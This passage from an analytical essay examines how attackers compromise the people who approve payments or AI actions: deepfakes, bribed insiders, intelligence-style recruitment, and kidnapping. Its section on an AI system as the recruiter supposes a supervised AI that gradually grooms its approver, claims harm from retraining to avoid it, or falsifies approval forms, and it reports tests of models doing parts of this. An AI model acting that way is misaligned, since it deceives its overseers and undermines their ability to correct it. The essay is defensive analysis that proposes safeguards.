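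The call was also a poor check because the criminals had arranged it. The employee had doubted their message, and the call settled his doubt. When he later contacted headquarters, he reached someone the criminals didn't control. Contacting headquarters a week earlier would probably have saved the money.

A fake executive on a video call could also tell an approver at an AI company to give someone access to a model's weights, because nothing in this method is specific to payments.

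### The Bybit transfer

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. According to NCC Group, a security company, at least three authorised signers had to approve the transaction. They approved it, believing it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

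The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that an interim investigation traced the attack to a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's approval software. From there the hackers changed what Bybit's staff saw. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes a screen showing what appeared to be a legitimate transfer to the intended destination, but the signatures gave the hackers control of the wallet. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive said all the signers saw the correct address. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same altered display.

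The signers also had a separate hardware device, but they approved the transaction without using it to verify the full details, according to Communications of the ACM. Such a device protects people only if it displays details they can understand and they take the time to check them.

The hackers had to break into a supplier to alter the signers' screens. The hospital company's AI system already writes the briefing and could easily be asked to fill in the approval form, so it could falsify what the approvers see without breaking into anything. The Bybit case shows that several honest, authorised people can miss a false form, though it is not evidence that an AI system would falsify one.

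### How often people recognise a fake

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The margin of error ran from 49 to 62 per cent, so participants may have done no better than guessing. A later analysis of still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent across 36 studies, slightly better than chance.

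Newer experiments cover all three kinds of material. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed students still faces and ten-second videos of strangers, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) also tested people on video. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online listening game with voices from 138 systems. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) both used ElevenLabs, a cheap commercial service, to clone the voices of particular people.

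| Experiment | Participants | Right about fakes | Right about real ones | Overall (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Video, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Voices, Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| Voice clones, Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
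| Voice clones, Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |

How well people detect fakes depends on the quality of the fakes. In the listening game, people caught 75 per cent of the fakes from an older family of systems but only 61 per cent of those from commercial services, which criminals can buy. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used fake faces and videos from tools and collections several years old, so people might do worse against current ones.

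How certain an approver feels is a poor guide to whether they have judged a video correctly. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about fake videos as about real ones, although they made more mistakes on the fakes.

An approver mostly needs to know who is speaking, which is a different question from whether a voice is synthetic. In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues played people two clips and asked whether the same person was talking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question using the voices of public figures, and they took the clone for the real person in 59 per cent of responses. The two studies used different speakers and recordings, so the gap is hard to interpret, but even the lower rate would be useful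 to a criminal who can try one company after another.

The controller knows her chief executive's voice better than these listeners knew the speakers, and she can notice that a request is odd. But most participants knew some of the material was fake, and nobody was hurrying them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used short scripts from scam calls, and accuracy fell to 37.5 per cent. The study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, so that figure is too uncertain to show that scam calls are harder to judge than other recordings.

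### What training and software add

Practice improves detection a little. The listening game gave players the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent among people who had played more than 15, levelling off after about 20. Diel and colleagues found an average of 65 per cent in experiments that tried to improve detection, some of which gave participants help from AI. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them.

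Software scored 94.5 per cent in the listening game, much better than people. But detectors often do badly on fakes unlike those in their training data. One detector scored 49 per cent on the videos used by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, because it labelled most of the real ones as fake.

Fraudulent calls are also rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one call in 1,000 about a payment is fake and the controller judges voices as well as the players in the listening game. She has a 71 per cent chance of catching the fake call, but she will also suspect about 359 of the 999 genuine ones. After a few weeks of wrongly suspecting colleagues, she will probably stop trusting her suspicions. Software that was wrong about 5.5 per cent of both fake and genuine calls would still raise about 58 false alarms for each fake it caught.

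Between 2021 and 2026, accuracy on fake voices in the game hardly changed, but accuracy on real ones fell from 73 to 64 per cent. Müller and Choong think listeners have begun to distrust genuine speech.

### What the FBI counts as business email compromise

Criminals can impersonate someone without a deepfake. In business email compromise, they imitate or take over a trusted email account and use it to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses in 2024 were $2.77 billion.

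The total covers individuals as well as companies, including home buyers who received false payment instructions in the name of a lawyer or title company. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the complaints. The total excludes anything victims did not report to the bureau's complaint centre.

Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and their losses of $30.3 million were 1 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because someone who receives a well-written email can't tell whether AI wrote it. The $30.3 million also depends heavily on single cases, since one more fraud the size of Arup's would have raised it by about 85 per cent. Still, ordinary email seems to remain good enough for most of these criminals.

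Account takeover is the FBI category closest to criminals posing as the account holder, with about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. The FBI warns that criminals gain access to accounts by impersonating the bank's support staff.

### Two payments that the banks held back

In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A month earlier, criminals had directed an elderly house buyer in Missouri to send $1.3 million to the same account, and the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze it. When the city's money arrived, the receiving bank contacted the bank in Oregon to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be false. The Oregon bank then recalled the wire.

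In August 2025, house buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email impersonating their lawyers. When they discovered the fraud, they told their bank, and the lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. The FBI then asked for a freeze and learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

In both cases the impersonation fooled the people who paid. The money was saved because it moved slowly and someone outside the original conversation intervened. The city was also lucky that the criminals had reused an account. Across all types of fraud, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 2025 and succeeded with 58 per cent of it.

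Bybit had no such pause, and the hackers soon split the cryptocurrency among dozens of wallets. Actions by a supervised AI also differ in whether they can be undone. The hospital company may be able to cancel a glove contract the next morning, but an AI developer can't recall a model's weights once someone has copied them.

### Why ringing back works better than looking harder

The controller can check the request by hanging up and ringing the chief executive on a number she already had. However convincing the fake was, the real chief executive knows whether he asked for the payment. To get past this check, a criminal would have to control his phone as well as imitate his voice. The call adds little delay to a genuine request, so she can make it every time without accusing anyone.

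Let f be the chance that an impersonation convinces her, s the chance that she skips the call back, and k the chance that the attacker controls the number she rings. The fraud succeeds with probability

f × (s + (1 − s) × k)

These values are assumptions. With f at 80 per cent and k at 1 per cent, the fraud succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time if she always rings back. If she skips one call in ten, it succeeds 8.7 per cent of the time. Training that halved f to 40 per cent would cut this to 4.4 per cent, but never skipping the call would cut it to 0.8 per cent without any training.

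Criminals therefore try to raise s. In the Arup case, they asked for secrecy, which gave the employee a reason not to consult anyone. Urgency works similarly. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people complied with scam calls even after voicing doubts, so suspicion alone isn't enough protection. The company can require confirmation for every new payee and change of bank details, and treat a request for secrecy as a reason to confirm.

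Rank is harder to deal with, because a junior employee who rings the chief financial officer to ask whether he really sent a message may fear looking foolish or insubordinate. If senior people can waive the check, criminals only have to impersonate senior people. The chief executive could help by forbidding payments on his word alone and by thanking employees who ring him to check.

The second channel has to be one the attacker does not also control. Calling a phone number given in the suspicious email reaches its sender, and a reply to a hijacked account reaches the hijacker. Even a known number can fail after a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million.

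In the hospital company, the AI system might keep the supplier directory, sort the email and answer the phones. If it entered a false bank account and a false phone number, the controller would call the number and hear the account confirmed. She needs contact details the system can't edit, such as a list the company compiled when it first signed each supplier, and a person at the other end who isn't relying on the same system for the answer.

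When someone calls the bank in the controller's name, the bank has to call her back. To guard against a false screen like Bybit's, whoever makes the confirming call has to read out the amount and account number, because a colleague who confirms only that "the transfer" is genuine may be looking at the same false screen.

Confirming a request works well for payments because an account number is either right or wrong. An approver at an AI developer can call a colleague to confirm that he wrote a risk assessment, but she won't know from his answer whether the assessment is sound or whether someone is paying him to mislead her.

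## How insiders are recruited

Calling a colleague back to check a message proves only that he sent it. If a competitor or a foreign intelligence service has recruited him, he will confirm the message in his own voice. Criminals recruit insiders too, but intelligence services have written the most about how to do it.

### From first meeting to regular work

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, divides recruiting and running an agent into six steps. An officer spots someone who may have useful access, assesses that access and the person's motives, and develops a relationship. The officer then recruits the person as a source, trains and handles them, and finally passes them to another officer or ends contact.

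Intelligence officers do much of the work of recruitment before they ask for anything secret. They do small favours, such as helping with a visa, which create a sense of obligation and a reason to meet again. The first request is also small, classically for an office's internal telephone directory, which isn't public but is hardly secret. Someone who has handed it over has accepted that sharing information is reasonable, and will want to behave consistently when the officer asks for more. The relationship can become close. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, a former officer recalls praying with a religious source from a country where religion was not allowed.

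*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, describes the recruitment of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was secretly collecting information for China. Bergersen was thinking of retiring into a well-paid consulting job, and Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan that would need partners. Kuo took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. He then asked Bergersen for public reports, and later for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed the reports were going to Taiwan. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Kuo putting folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen went to prison for passing on defence secrets.

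Kuo began even earlier with James Fondren, a retired air force officer with a new consulting business. Kuo became his only client, paying $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper. About four years later, Fondren took a Defense Department job with a Top Secret clearance. He kept writing the papers, and some now contained classified information. To detect the risk when he was hired, investigators would have had to look into who his client really was.

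### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

Intelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the scheme to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, is the usual example of an insider motivated by money. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000, and was eventually paid an estimated $2.7 million. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years because of her ideology. She did it without pay, and her agency gave her awards and promotions during that time. Payne and Mienie (2023) use the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who looked down on his own organisation, as an example of someone motivated by ego.

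Compromise means blackmail, often over an affair that the blackmailers arranged. It was the main motive of only five of the 209 American offenders in Herbig's study, and all five began before 1980. The usual threats were to harm relatives in communist Eastern Europe or to reveal that someone was gay. Both threats lost much of their force after the Berlin Wall fell and Americans became more accepting of homosexuality.

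CIA training discourages coercion because coerced sources are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. These drawbacks matter less to an attacker who needs one signature from an approver than to an intelligence service that wants years of reports.

Burkett argues that MICE is too simple and leads officers to treat sources as flawed people they must control. He thinks money explains why Ames went to the embassy but not why he continued, since Ames had planned to make only one sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who met Ames, told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety, then asked who inside the KGB might expose him to the CIA. By Cherkashin's account, Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. Ames later said the money had mattered because it showed he was not a failure, which sounds more like ego.

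Analysts can also assign the same recruit to different categories. Burkett uses Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, as an example of ideology. Payne and Mienie add grievance to the scheme as a fifth motive and use Penkovsky as an example of it, because he felt he had been denied a promotion.

As an alternative, Burkett proposes RASCLS, which takes its name from six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

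| Principle | How a recruiter uses it |
|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Does a favour that the target will want to return |
| Authority | Suggests that a powerful organisation is behind the offer |
| Scarcity | Says the opportunity will soon be gone |
| Commitment and consistency | Gets agreement to something small, then asks for more |
| Liking | Finds shared interests and flatters the target |
| Social proof | Mentions other people who have done the same |

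The six principles have some experimental support. For example, people who first heard a burdensome request agreed to a lighter one more often than people who heard only the lighter one. The evidence from spying is weaker, because Burkett explains successful recruitments after the fact, and the principles are broad enough to fit most friendships. A fair test would also include people who turned recruiters down. Still, an employer can use MICE to think about who might be vulnerable, and an approver can use RASCLS to recognise an approach while it is happening.

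### What 209 American cases show

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, grouping them by when they began and identifying each person's only or main motive.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
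| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, and ingratiation means spying to please someone, such as a lover or a handler. In the latest group, divided loyalties had become almost as common a motive as money. Most of these people had several motives. When Herbig includes lesser motives, money played a part for 37 of the 67, ingratiation for 22 and a wish for recognition for 18.

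Herbig thinks the rise in divided loyalties is partly due to how she defines espionage, since the latest group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. Her team also had to infer motives from published accounts, including what spies said in their own defence after their arrest.

The study can include only spies whom the authorities discovered, and Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly others. This probably makes money look like a more common motive than it is, because spending attracts attention. Montes had no unexplained income, but Ames paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work while earning less than $70,000 a year.

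Of the 66 offenders in the latest group, 39 volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited another 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited the remaining 16, about a quarter of the group. The true share recruited by intelligence services may be higher, because the FBI watches the embassies that volunteers tend to contact and so has a better chance of catching volunteers. But a company that only teaches approvers to be wary of strangers would miss those who offer to sell their approval and those recruited by a friend or relative.

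An approver can also do harm with less risk of discovery than most of these spies faced. They had to copy documents and get them to someone else, whereas an approver only has to sign an approval, which is already part of her job.

### What criminals offered at Coinbase and the BBC

Criminals bribed overseas customer support agents to copy customer data from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). The agents could not move money, and the criminals got no passwords. The criminals wanted names, addresses and account details to pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Such data can also help kidnappers choose victims.

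Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Coinbase expected the theft to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, although the theft affected fewer than 1 per cent of the customers who traded each month (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that two people had illegally accessed a client's information and that it believed a wider criminal campaign had recruited them. Lawyers for customers have accused a TaskUs employee in India of stealing data from September 2024 onwards, in a civil lawsuit described by Fortune (2025). They allege that she photographed up to 200 customer records a day, sold them for $200 each and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her device, according to Infosecurity Magazine's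 *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

In *'You'll never need to work again'*, the BBC reporter Joe Tidy describes a much cruder approach. In July 2025 he received a message from someone who claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware gang that breaks into organisations' computers and demands payment. This person offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25 per cent. The sender also promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, to show that the gang would pay.

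The recruiter skipped most of the intelligence officer's sequence and made his offer in the first message. He apparently believed, wrongly, that Tidy had high-level access to BBC systems. He still used several RASCLS principles. He sent a link to a US government warning about Medusa as proof of the gang's importance, claimed that many other employees had cooperated, and set a deadline of midnight on Monday. Tidy had been playing along, and his editor knew. When Tidy stalled, the hackers flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would accept one by mistake. The BBC cut off Tidy's access to its systems as a precaution, and the recruiter later disappeared.

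### The price of an insider

If the allegations about the TaskUs employee are right and she sold every record, she received about $2 million. Coinbase's expected costs were 90 to 200 times as much. The comparison is rough, because those costs were not the criminals' profit and other agents took bribes too. The alleged price also looks high, since 200 records a day would come to $40,000 a day, in a job whose low wages, Fortune reports, made workers susceptible to bribes. The gap between bribe and loss may be wider in a Brazilian case Tidy mentions, where police say an IT worker's sale of his login details led to losses of $100 million.

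Medusa offered Tidy a share of the proceeds, so apart from the deposit, the gang would owe him nothing if the attack failed. A supplier to the hospital company could make the same kind of offer. In the earlier example, capturing both approvers was worth $100,000 a year to the supplier before automation and $2.5 million afterwards. If it promised each approver a quarter, automation would raise each bribe from $25,000 to $625,000. The supplier would keep the remaining $1.25 million if it succeeded. At a one in ten chance of success, that is worth $125,000 on average, about three times the original $40,000 cost of trying.

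The company could raise the controller's pay, but it can't match $625,000 a year for every approver, so it mainly has to make bribes hard to earn and easy to detect.

### An AI system as the recruiter

AI could help human recruiters. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, has chapters on AI in the recruitment cycle and on the legal and ethical limits of using it. A supervised AI that tried to recruit its own approver would have a different advantage, because the early steps of recruitment would already be done.

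The company has already chosen the controller who approves contracts and put her in daily contact with the purchasing system. Over a thousand contracts a year, the system can learn what worries her and which tasks she hates, and doing her favours is part of its normal work. It may never need to make an offer. Kuo had to ask Bergersen to break the law, but the system only needs the controller to sign contracts. Its requests could grow so gradually that she never has a clear point at which to refuse. This argument is based on how humans recruit insiders and does not show that AI systems do the same.

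Researchers have observed AI systems carrying out parts of this sequence. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent researched real software maintainers (assessment) and then invented supporters for its code (social proof), but it failed to win approval. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to spot susceptible users, though the users were simulated. Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to the fictional junior researcher's conscience and used scarcity by warning that the evidence might soon disappear. None of these systems spent months building a relationship with a real approver or got a real approver to agree to a harmful action.

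Ideology would probably suit an AI system better than money, because an appeal to principle requires no payment, and payments leave records. For example, if the system claimed that a planned retraining would hurt it, an approver who thinks AI systems may be able to suffer might refuse the retraining or approve something that lets the system avoid it. Human spies have reasoned in similar ways. Montes told a court that she "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who passed US military documents to Israel, said he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

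Herbig's study includes no case of loyalty to a machine, so its cases are only parallels. People may feel much less for a purchasing system than for a country. But written contact can sustain strong feelings. Hanssen showed his attachment to his Russian handlers in letters he left for them, and in one he wrote "I hate silence". An approver could also be wrong about whom she is helping. Bergersen thought he was helping Taiwan, and an approver who thinks she is protecting an AI system may be helping whoever wrote its instructions.

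The FBI had to hide cameras in rental cars in Kuo's case, but the company can keep every message between the system and the controller. Someone who doesn't work with either of them could read a sample covering several months, because no single contract will show that the requests are growing. A request to keep something from colleagues should count as a warning sign whatever the reason given.

A claim about the system's welfare might be true, so a company that treated every such claim as manipulation could ignore a real harm. The company could appoint someone with no say over the system's contracts or retraining to investigate these claims. The controller could then report a concern that troubled her without having to resolve it through her own decisions about what to approve.

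## Violence and kidnapping used to force an authorisation

Criminals may be able to force an approver to sign within a day by holding her family at gunpoint. Recruiting her as a willing insider takes longer, and she can refuse.

In a *tiger kidnapping*, criminals hold a hostage so that someone with access will commit a crime for them, usually a theft. The name refers to how they stalk their victims beforehand. IFSEC Global's *Eye of the tiger* describes the aim as forcing someone else to become a criminal. The person being coerced may have very little money, whereas an ordinary kidnapper wants the family's own money, as in the National Crime Agency's example of a wealthy industrialist's family who must pay £8 million to get a daughter back.

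Statistics on the crime are poor, partly because prosecutors charge it as several other offences. In one alleged case, *The Queen v Michael Patrick Clarke and Stephen Paul McStravick*, the charges were robbery, false imprisonment and kidnapping (McCloskey, 2010).

### The two keyholders of the Northern Bank

On 19 December 2004, armed men abducted two employees of the Northern Bank in Belfast. By the following night, the gang had stolen £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, but the IRA denied it.

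Much of what is known about the robbery comes from the 2008 trial of Chris Ward, one of the two employees, whom prosecutors accused of helping the gang. Their case depended on how he came to be on duty that day. They eventually offered no further evidence, and the judge acquitted him, according to 4NI's *Northern Bank trial collapses*.

The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports the prosecutors' account. On a Sunday evening, men dressed as police officers came to the home of Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and said that a relative had been in an accident. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied him and his wife up, and drove her away. Other men took over Ward's home, kept his family there and brought him to McMullan's house, where the gang told both men what to do.

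The gang knew that McMullan had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget it. They also tried to make their threat believable. McMullan testified that they said it made no difference to them whether they got 30 years for murder or for kidnapping (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*).

On Monday the two men went to work separately, carrying phones the gang had given them. McMullan sent staff home early. That evening Ward carried a bag containing about £1 million to someone waiting at a bus stop. *A perfect crime* (Pogatchnik, 2004) describes this as a trial run, after which the gang decided that nobody had alerted the police. A van then drove up to the bank's secure entrance. The two men entered the codes for the outer and inner doors, and bank employees loaded the cash. The van came back for a second load. No member of the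 gang entered the building, and the police heard nothing until three hours after the van had left. The hostages survived, though one needed treatment for hypothermia.

The gang that robbed a Northern Ireland bank in 2004 took two men because the bank required two people to open its vaults. One held the managerial key and the other the supervisory key. John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, guessed at the time that the vault had two combinations so that no one person knew both (Associated Press' *Record $39M Robbed From N. Ireland Bank* (2004)).

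A two-person rule works well against one dishonest employee, because the other can refuse. In Belfast both keyholders were honest, but they had the same reason to obey the gang. The rule also made it clear to the gang exactly whom to abduct. According to Ward's lawyer, the rota hung on the inside of a door where 35 to 40 staff, as well as cleaners, guards and delivery workers, could read it (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*).

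Dual control did mean that the robbery needed more people. O'Connor estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four guarding each family, so holding a second family took perhaps four extra people. That was a small expense when £26.5 million split among twelve comes to £2.2 million each. The gang probably kept much less than that, because £16.5 million of the haul was in new notes whose serial numbers the bank knew, and the bank soon replaced its whole series of notes.

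Other safeguards failed too. The Irish Times' *Pensioner on duty during Northern Bank raid* reports that a guard was watching the security cameras while the two men emptied the vaults. But he would have seen authorised employees moving cash at a cash centre. Ward's lawyer also claimed that a panic button wasn't connected. A working button might have made no difference, because pressing it would have endangered the families of the people best placed to do so.

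A similar method worked in England in February 2006. Men posing as police officers stopped Colin Dixon, who managed a Securitas cash depot in Kent, on his way home. They told his wife that he had crashed his car, and abducted her and his child. That night Dixon walked up to the depot with a gang member in police uniform, and an inexperienced operator let them in. The gang tied up 14 workers and left with almost £53 million. Dixon's employer had trained him to vary his route and to stay in his car if the police stopped him, but he got out when the false officer told him to.

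The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) wrote in *Kent Robbery* that not much protects against such an attack, because these systems need trusted people, who can be "fooled, bribed, or threatened". He recommended designing the systems so that one person can't subvert them. The Belfast robbery shows that requiring two people may not be enough if an attacker can find both and reach their families on the same night.

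### Wrench attacks and how to count them

Cryptocurrency holders can control large sums from a phone, so an attacker can force a transfer without sending them anywhere. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of these crimes. It drew on interviews with ten victims and experts and on 146 news articles, and broke the attacks down into steps. Bentham's Gaze's follow-up, *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), reports that a quarter of the attacks in the study took place during trades between individuals, and that attacks have increased rapidly since.

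The most detailed recent figures come from CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company. It counts only public attacks that it can verify, whereas the French interior ministry counts those that French authorities record.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified attacks worldwide | 39 | 52 |
| In France | 10 | 33 |
| Everywhere else | 29 | 19 |
| Home invasions | 1 | 20 |
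| Kidnappings | 12 | 16 |
| Recorded exposure | $10.5 million | $124 million |
| French interior ministry's count for France | 45 | 77 |

The worldwide increase of a third is entirely French. Outside France, the number of verified attacks fell by about a third.

Even the French increase is probably smaller than it looks in CertiK's data. CertiK's count for France more than tripled, while the ministry's rose by 71 per cent. CertiK's count was 22 per cent of the ministry's in 2025 and 43 per cent in 2026, which suggests that a larger share of attacks became public. If the share had stayed at 22 per cent, CertiK would have found about 17 French attacks in 2026, and its worldwide total would have fallen to 36. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of incident. But both show a real and serious rise in France, and the ministry's higher figure suggests that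 CertiK misses many attacks.

The jump in home invasions may also be partly due to how attacks are labelled. CertiK classifies each attack by the main method visible in its sources, so an analyst could plausibly label an attack in which a family is tied up at home as either a home invasion or a kidnapping. If every attack has only one label, the number of attacks in categories other than home invasion, kidnapping, torture and murder fell from 21 to 11.

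The $124 million total includes ransom demands, partial payments and money that the authorities later froze or recovered, so it is not the amount stolen. In one Malaysian case, kidnappers demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit. The family reportedly paid 3 million, and the authorities recovered 2.46 million, which left the kidnappers with 0.54 million at most. The recorded value of this kidnapping can therefore vary almost twentyfold, depending on which figure an analyst uses. A single attack in Britain, in which the victim surrendered about $24 million, makes up almost a fifth of the total.

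CertiK sells security assessments to executives who fear such attacks and advertises them at the end of its report, so it benefits when readers are alarmed. But it explains what its financial figures include and warns against treating its annual projection as a forecast.

The organisers of these attacks often hire others to carry them out. CertiK describes organisers who choose targets and launder the proceeds, and young men who are paid a fixed fee to commit the violence. French authorities have arrested about 200 people this year in cases linked to cryptocurrency kidnappings and extortion, several dozen of them minors. If most of those arrested are hired attackers, the organisers' expected punishment stays low. The arrangement would also suit a foreign state, or in principle an AI system, since neither would have to be physically present.

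### What makes a person worth coercing

Kidnappers have to keep control of the situation until the action they want has taken effect. Suppose they must hold n households for T hours, and that in each household there is a chance h every hour that someone raises the alarm. Let s be the share of the action's value, V, that they can keep once their victims are free to talk. If the alarms are independent, the expected gain is

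(1 − h)^(n × T) × s × V

and the attack pays if this exceeds its cost, C. A target is attractive when n is 1, T is short and s is close to 1, which means that the person can act alone, with immediate effect, and that nobody can undo the result. A public identity and reachable relatives lower C, because the attacker can find the target cheaply and has something to threaten.

The table assumes that h is 2 per cent.

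| Target | Chance that no alarm is raised |
|---|---|
| One person, one hour | 98% |
| Two people, 24 hours | 38% |
| Two people, 72 hours | 5% |

A well-prepared gang can lower h. In Belfast, the gang arranged for Ward's family to contact anyone who might miss them on the Monday. The formula also leaves out the attacker's need to check that the victim is obeying. The Belfast gang checked with a trial run, but a robber standing behind someone with a cryptocurrency wallet only has to watch the screen.

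**Sole power to act.** The hospital company needs two signatures, so a kidnapper would have to hold two households hostage, or only one if the other approver has already taken a bribe. An employee's access matters more than their seniority. In Dublin in 2009, a gang got €7.6 million by forcing a 24-year-old junior bank employee to remove it while they held his girlfriend and two others hostage. At an AI developer, a little-known employee who can approve access to a model's weights without a second approver may be a better target than the chief executive. If a kidnapper forced the chief executive to release an unsafe model, hundreds of colleagues would see the unexplained decision and could object.

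Automation removes some of those witnesses. The Belfast keyholders had to get colleagues out of the way and move the cash past a guard. An AI system that receives a valid approval carries out the action, unless someone has designed it to detect unusual approvals, such as one given at three in the morning.

A supervised AI can act within seconds of getting consent. The approver's location also matters. The Northern Bank gang had to send its victims back to work, where they spent hours among people they could have told. If the controller can approve a payment from her kitchen, attackers never have to let her out of their sight, so they need only a home invasion rather than a tiger kidnapping.

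**Irreversibility.** The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) cites researcher Lukasz Olejnik's point that people who hold their own cryptocurrency have no bank to halt, slow or reverse a transfer. Most of the controller's work is much safer, because the company can cancel a contract once she is free. Violence also can't be kept up for a year. Even if all four contracts the approvers sign in a day were the crooked supplier's, a day of coercion would gain him only $200,000 and expose him to a long prison sentence, so bribery suits him better. Kidnapping makes more sense for an attacker who wants one very valuable action that can't be reversed, such as a large payment or a copy of a model's weights.

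**Public identity.** Attackers now often find cryptocurrency holders by combining social media with leaked records, some of them sold by insiders. An approver may be just as easy to find. The controller's name is on a thousand contracts a year, and a company that publishes its safety procedures may publish the job titles of the people who decide. The duty rota is more sensitive than either, as the Belfast robbery showed. The AI system probably needs the rota to route its requests, and it also writes to suppliers all day. The company should therefore check that the system won't reveal to a supplier who will sign on a given day.

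**Reachable relatives.** CertiK warns that attackers can threaten a spouse, parent, child, assistant or close friend instead of the main target, and that these people usually take fewer precautions. Almost every approver has someone like this, and the company can do little about it except protect homes, so it has to work on the other conditions. Schneier observes that time locks on vaults protect bank managers' families, since a manager who can't open the vault isn't worth threatening. But the lock protects the family only if the robbers know about it before they choose their victim. A secret safeguard may save the money but leave a relative held by kidnappers who think the approver is refusing to cooperate.

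### Violence that doesn't ask for an approval

An attack on the head of an AI company may be meant to punish her or attract attention rather than to force a decision. For example, someone might set fire to an executive's car because he hates what her company is building, without asking her to approve anything. An extortionist, by contrast, demands a specific act, usually by a deadline.

A threat of violence against an executive unless her company stops training a model falls somewhere between the two. It contains a demand, but she could announce a halt and resume training once the police had made her safe, so the attacker would have to keep up the threat for as long as the halt was meant to last. Repeated attacks could influence her even without a demand, if she began to avoid decisions that might provoke another one.

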